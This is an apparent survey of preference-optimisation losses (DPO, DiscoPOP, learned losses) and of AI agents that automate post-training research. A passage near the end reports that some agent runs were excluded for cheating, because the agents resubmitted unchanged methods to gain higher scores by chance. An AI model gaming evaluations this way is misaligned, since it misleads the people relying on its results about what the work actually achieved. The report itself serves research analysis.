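*Tulu 3* also introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy generates an answer, and a program checks it against a known solution or a list of required features. In Tülu 3, a correct answer received a reward of 10 and any other answer received 0. PPO then trained the policy on these rewards, with the usual KL penalty.

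The first gains from RLVR were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Ai2 ran RLVR for 65 hours and DPO for 10, using eight GPUs for each. Checkable rewards did not prevent over-optimisation, since average scores usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

A year later, the gains were much larger. The table shows scores for Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model, after each of its three training stages. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the AlpacaEval figure is length-controlled.

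| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced the largest gain in chat quality. Reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain but greatly improved results in competition mathematics. Stronger models wrote many of the preferred responses used for DPO, so its gains partly reflect what the policy learned from those models.

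Ai2 tested whether the DPO stage was still worth keeping. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 across ten benchmarks after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. Repeated evaluations of one model typically varied by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a single benchmark, so the 2.2-point gain from adding DPO to reinforcement learning is probably more than evaluation noise, although Ai2 trained each version only once.

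### DPO in the pipelines of 2026

*WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern training recipe, but some developers skip DPO. JetBrains went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning for Mellum 2. JetBrains could check the answer to every training prompt with a program, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that a learned reward model would only have added noise.

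DPO is a closer alternative to reinforcement learning on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) chose reinforcement learning for these requests too, using an existing open reward model, so that the training signal would apply to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset. It also deducted points from overlong responses, much as R-DPO penalizes each token.

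Developers who still use DPO disagree about its settings. *Limite 1B* uses the same length-normalised loss and β as Olmo 3. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, rejects normalisation and sets β to 0.5 for responses of up to 64,000 tokens. For two responses of 10,000 tokens, a normalised β of 5 is equivalent to 0.0005 in ordinary DPO, a thousandth of LLM-jp-4's value. At β = 0.5, the gradient weight falls below 1% once the margin reaches 10, which is a change of only 0.001 per token at this length.

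Other companies have also adopted variants. Lambert lists Liquid AI's LFM2, which used length-normalised DPO before a final round of RLVR, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which combined DPO with Jung and colleagues' classifier loss. Nvidia had introduced its own variant, RPO, only 18 months earlier. The repeated use of length-normalised DPO is weaker evidence of its merit than independent choices would be, because Ai2 made both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and later developers may have copied Ai2's choice without testing others.

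Poor results from DPO can come from the training setup rather than the loss. The developers of Instella-MoE trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs and found that DPO made their model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe worked on an ordinary dense model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and uses extra mechanisms to balance the load among them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) notes that these mechanisms were set up for much higher learning rates than DPO uses. When the developers switched them off, DPO with the same loss function improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

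These reports come almost entirely from developers who publish their methods. Closed laboratories disclose little about their losses, so the least is known about the losses used for the strongest models. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, suspects that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

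## Automated search: losses proposed by a language model or learned from data

People wrote every loss in the technical reports above. Lu and colleagues suspected that human creativity was limiting these losses, and in 2024 they had GPT-4 write new ones. If they were right, a search through many candidates should find a loss clearly better than DPO. Later projects gave AI agents control over more of the training process, up to all of post-training.

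### How GPT-4 searched for a loss

The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a machine-learning researcher, to be creative and to draw on the literature on classification losses. It included code for four existing losses and the MT-Bench score each had produced: 7.89 for DPO, 7.88 for the hinge loss, 7.84 for IPO and 7.60 for a paired version of KTO. Each round then had five steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote a short rationale, a name and Python code for a new loss.
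2. A unit test checked the code. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
3. The new loss trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had already been through SFT, for two epochs on about 7,000 preference pairs.
4. A GPT-4 judge scored the trained model on MT-Bench.
5. GPT-4 received the score and proposed the next loss.

Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses this way. They kept every other setting fixed, including β = 0.05.

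In the published log of one run, GPT-4 mostly recombined familiar parts, such as a required lead, a hinge term or extra weight on hard examples. It sometimes misread the scores, for instance writing that a loss with 7.74 had slightly outperformed DPO. A coding mistake turned its attempt at label smoothing into conservative DPO with ε = 0.55, which assumes that more than half of the labels are wrong, so training pushed the policy slightly towards the rejected responses. The loss scored only 6.43, and GPT-4 concluded that smoothing did not suit the task, but this score is not evidence against ordinary label smoothing.

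A different mistake led to one of the better losses. GPT-4 proposed giving recent examples more weight, but its code weighted them by their position in the batch, which is unrelated to their age. This loss scored 7.87. GPT-4 then adapted the idea to give half weight to pairs with a negative margin, and that loss scored 7.94. The scores did help the search overall. In a small test on image classification, GPT-4 found worse losses without them.

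### The DiscoPOP loss

Lu and colleagues named one of the discovered losses DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization. With z = βρ,

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + w · e^(−z), where w = σ(z/0.05)

The first term is DPO's logistic loss and the second is an exponential loss. The weight w moves from the first to the second as the margin goes from negative to positive. At β = 0.05, w is simply σ(ρ), which gives these values:

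| Margin ρ | w | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.00 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.576 | 0.777 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

DPO's loss always falls as the margin ρ grows, but DiscoPOP's rises between ρ = −2.37 and ρ = 1.44. In this range, DiscoPOP shifts weight from the logistic curve to the higher exponential curve, which raises the loss faster than the growing margin lowers it. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so the first training step pushes the margin down, about 1.6 times as hard as DPO pushes it up. Tang and colleagues had required the loss to slope downward at zero to rule this out.

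Training still works, probably because the stretch is narrow. For 200-token responses it spans less than 0.02 per token, so ordinary variation between training steps could move most pairs across it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the odd shape might help by adding randomness or acting as a curriculum. Another discovered loss, a fixed equal blend of the same two curves, has no such stretch and is the closest thing to a control. It scored about the same as DiscoPOP on MT-Bench and 2.5 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

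Lu and colleagues also propose that mislabelled or ambiguous pairs get trapped in the stretch. When they trained a small model to write positive film reviews, 1.35% of the pairs lay between the two turning points. Their two responses differed in reward by 0.98 on average, against 3.90 for the rest. But the pairs below the stretch seem to have been almost as close in reward, with an average difference of 1.14. The paper gives this figure for the pairs above the stretch, but the overall average only works out if the figures for the pairs above and below are swapped. Pairs with similar rewards may therefore end up with low margins whatever the shape of the loss.

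### Whether DiscoPOP beat DPO

The table lists the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues selected, along with two DPO models. One is their own run, and the other is the official Hugging Face model whose training recipe they followed. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points.

| Loss | Form | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
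| DPO, official model | Logistic | 7.810 | 14.73 |
| DPO, own run | Logistic | 7.888 | 12.81 |
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, mixed by the variance of the margins | 7.978 | 11.41 |
| AQL | Logistic and hinge | 7.953 | 13.63 |
| PADLL | Logistic, half weight for negative margins | 7.941 | 14.89 |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge | 7.931 | 15.55 |
| CELL | Logistic and exponential in equal parts | 7.925 | 12.26 |
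| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential, mixed by the margin | 7.916 | 14.78 |
| PFL | Logistic or hinge, depending on the policy's ranking | 7.900 | 10.67 |

DiscoPOP scores 0.028 higher than DPO on MT-Bench, while the two DPO models differ by 0.078. Even the top scorer's lead of 0.09 could be luck. Repeated runs of one loss might have a standard deviation of 0.06, which would fit the gap between the DPO models. The best of 20 equally good losses would then score about 0.11 above their average by chance, and the search tried about 100.

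AlpacaEval 2 was not used in the search, so it is a better test than MT-Bench. DBAQL, the top scorer on MT-Bench, scored lower than either DPO model on AlpacaEval 2. The two benchmarks' rankings of the seven losses are almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.14). DiscoPOP beat Lu and colleagues' own DPO run by 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but was level with the official DPO model.

The other tests were also close. On Reddit summaries, DPO did slightly better than DiscoPOP when compared against summaries that people had preferred. On film reviews, DiscoPOP earned somewhat higher rewards than DPO at β between 0.025 and 0.1.

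DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out for its unusual shape and its consistent results on the other tasks. Because those tasks influenced the choice of DiscoPOP, they are a less independent test of it.

DiscoPOP also failed at extreme values of β in the film-review experiment. At β = 0.01, the model kept writing mostly negative reviews. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The search had used only β = 0.05. The failures may be due to w's dependence on βρ, which means that changing β widens or narrows the range of margins over which the loss rises. At β = 0.01, the loss rises between margins of −11.9 and 7.2, so a pair can settle at −11.9. At β = 2.5, that range is less than 0.1 wide. Lu and colleagues suspect that large gradients there caused the collapse and suggest limiting them.

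### Learning a loss on simulated robots

Training a language model to test each candidate limits a search to perhaps a hundred losses. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used much less compute per trial by searching on simulated robot tasks, where they could measure the true reward exactly.

They started from the KL penalty in DPO's derivation and replaced it with a broader family of distances, each defined by a function called a mirror map. The map determines how the loss turns a probability into a score. Their one-stage family has the form

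loss = −ψ(π(y_w)) − λ · g(h(π(y_w)) − h(π(y_l)))

where h comes from the mirror map, g is applied to the difference between the scores, and ψ sets the imitation term. All three must be increasing functions. With ψ = log, g = log σ and h the log-odds, this is ORPO. A two-stage family keeps the reference model and drops the imitation term, and it contains DPO.

Alfano and colleagues represented the unknown functions with small neural networks and adjusted the networks' parameters with an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, they made 256 slightly different versions of the loss, trained an agent with each, and moved the parameters towards the versions that had produced higher rewards. Each search ran for 256 generations, training 65,536 agents in total. They report using four L40S GPUs for all their experiments.

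In the main task, a simulated four-legged "ant" that could already run had to learn from 1,280 preference pairs to run without using one leg. The starting agent earned a reward of 1,700 on this task, and the agent it was meant to match earned 3,900. Alfano and colleagues also flipped some labels, or mixed in pairs where both runs came from the same agent.

When they fixed g = log σ, as in DPO, the one-stage search arrived at versions of CPO and the two-stage search at DPO. Tens of thousands of trials thus led back to two formulas that people had already written. Allowing g to vary gave better results on the ant:

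| Loss | Clean pairs | Mixed pairs | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Learned on mixed pairs | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
| Learned with 30% flipped | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

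The last loss beat every hand-made loss in the table under all four conditions, although the search used only one of those conditions. The learned losses kept pushing the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected runs apart after the preferred run had become more likely, and they pushed harder as the gap grew, which is the opposite of what IPO was designed to do.

This behaviour did not carry over to language models, where Alfano and colleagues report that the losses with a learned g performed poorly, though they give no scores for them. The learned versions of CPO did about as well as CPO itself. Alfano and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, because preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write, while the ant data covered its task well. The learned functions also had irregular shapes outside the narrow range of values that occurred in the ant task.

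They then used what they learned from the search to write a new loss by hand. It combines an SFT term with a logistic preference term that includes SimPO's required lead, and it shifts weight from the SFT term to the preference term during training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the resulting responses against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. The table gives win rates for the best of three schedules.

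| Model and data | DPO, raw | New loss, raw | DPO, length-controlled | New loss, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, DPO Mix | 30.7 | 35.4 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B, Capybara | 37.9 | 39.4 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO Mix | 32.8 | 41.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

The correction for length removes most of the gain. Alfano and colleagues conclude that each of their insights transferred, but their results for the schedules contradict this. On the ant, the schedule that did best on language models came last of the three under every condition, and the other two also swapped places. The best schedule for language models spends about three quarters of training on SFT before switching to preferences. This is close to the usual two-stage pipeline, which their DPO baseline followed with three epochs of SFT and one of DPO.

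### Agents that design training methods

By 2026, AI agents could run much more of the research process and were searching beyond formulas for preference pairs. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for improvements to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Gemini 3 Pro proposed changes, implemented them and wrote up why each had helped or failed. The search covered 64 algorithms, each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on eight A100 GPUs.

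The best algorithm raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. Xia and colleagues call these results held-out, but the search used the same average to choose which algorithms to develop, so there was no independent test. About 4 points of the gain come from solving six more problems from two AIME competitions, where a problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct.

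One of the main discoveries is also nearly identical to what GRPO already does. It divides each answer's advantage over the group by the square root of the mean squared reward minus the squared mean reward. This is the same standard deviation GRPO uses, and the two formulas differ only in how they avoid dividing by very small numbers. The agent changed the format penalty and another setting at the same time, and either change could explain the gain.

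Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to preference losses in *AutoPref*, but for models that plan delivery routes and factory schedules. A language model first searched for a loss on individual pairs, then for a rule that weights the pairs. Automatic checks removed faulty candidates, and brief training runs compared the rest. Gu and colleagues froze the winning losses and trained new models with the full training budget, including on problem sizes the search had not used. The discovered losses beat the best hand-made ones in every case. This is the cleanest success for automated loss design among these studies, although each loss is specific to one kind of problem and none was used to train a language model.

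Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten faults, such as sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They could change both the data and the training method, but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and each search scored roughly 150 methods. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods kept their gains on larger models and reduced the faults in most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

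For comparison, the study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of these faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy measurements.

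Two other findings from the study are relevant to Lu and colleagues' claim about creativity. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The variety of the agents' ideas also stayed flat or fell slightly as their scores rose, so persistent testing may have mattered more than originality.

In *Athanor* (2026), four agents carried out all the post-training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 104 hours, they raised its average on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, and on a matching held-out set from 9.2 to 48.2. Qwen's own instruction-tuned release scored 66.5 and 47.9. The agents achieved this by combining known methods and fixing problems they found through measurement, without needing a new kind of loss.

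| Study | What the search could change | Trials | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Preference loss | About 100, each 30 minutes on eight A100s | AlpacaEval 2, summaries and film reviews, which also influenced the final choice |
| Alfano and colleagues | Three functions inside a preference loss | 65,536 small agents per search | Other data conditions, then language models |
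| Xia and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning algorithm | 64, on eight A100s | None |
| Gu and colleagues | Preference loss and pair weights | Short runs from two starting points | New problem sizes |
| Chen and colleagues | Data and training method | About 150 per fault, each 30 minutes on one H200 | Hidden benchmark, simulated conversations, larger models |
| *Athanor* | All of post-training | 104 hours with four agents | Matching set of tasks |

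### What people still chose by hand

Lu and colleagues made several choices that shaped the result of their search, although they describe it as free of expert intervention. The most restrictive was to give the loss code written by GPT-4 only four numbers per pair, the total log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model. Because the code did not receive the length of either response, the search could not have found length normalisation, which helped more than any other component that Zhao and colleagues added to plain DPO.

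The starting examples also mattered. All seven selected losses are built from logistic, hinge and exponential curves, and the prompt included the first two. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that complete implementations can discourage agents from trying anything new. They cite an earlier benchmark in which agents given working code only tuned its settings.

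People also chose the benchmark. MT-Bench is quick to run but does not distinguish well between good models. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed to improve the score on only one benchmark did not generalise, so they used three to five benchmarks for each fault. Goldie and colleagues found that discovered algorithms often did worse on hidden datasets than on those used during the search.

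After the search, Lu and colleagues edited five of the seven losses. In these, GPT-4's code had left β out of some or all of the calculation, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss as well as its scale. They corrected this by inserting the constant 0.05, so DiscoPOP's published formula is partly their work.

Even a sensible safety check depends on a judgement about what makes a loss good. Gu and colleagues reject any loss whose gradients do not reverse when the preferred and rejected solutions are swapped. DiscoPOP would fail this test at margins between 1.44 and 2.37.

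Agents can also exploit loopholes in the setup people give them. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. In some of those runs, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Random variation can also inflate the score when a search keeps the best of many single runs, even without cheating.

### The cost of trying a loss

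One trial in the DiscoPOP search took about 4 GPU-hours, and 100 trials took about 17 GPU-days, not counting GPT-4's fees. Carefully testing a hand-made loss takes far more compute than one such trial. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison took about 81 GPU-days per loss. At 4 GPU-hours each, the 48 settings that Meng and colleagues may have tried for SimPO would take 8 GPU-days per model, about half as much as the DiscoPOP search.

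The search took little compute per formula because it tested each one only once, at settings chosen for DPO. A loss that needed a different β or learning rate would have scored badly, and GPT-4 would have proposed another. A researcher with only one idea has good reason to keep adjusting the settings until it works. The single test therefore gave weaker evidence about each loss than repeated tuning would have.

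Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost at most $960, excluding GPUs, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher who spent all eight hours on a single idea. For that money, the agents could learn from about 150 results, while the researcher had no results to learn from. A fairer test of human intuition would let researchers see their results and try again as often as the agents did.
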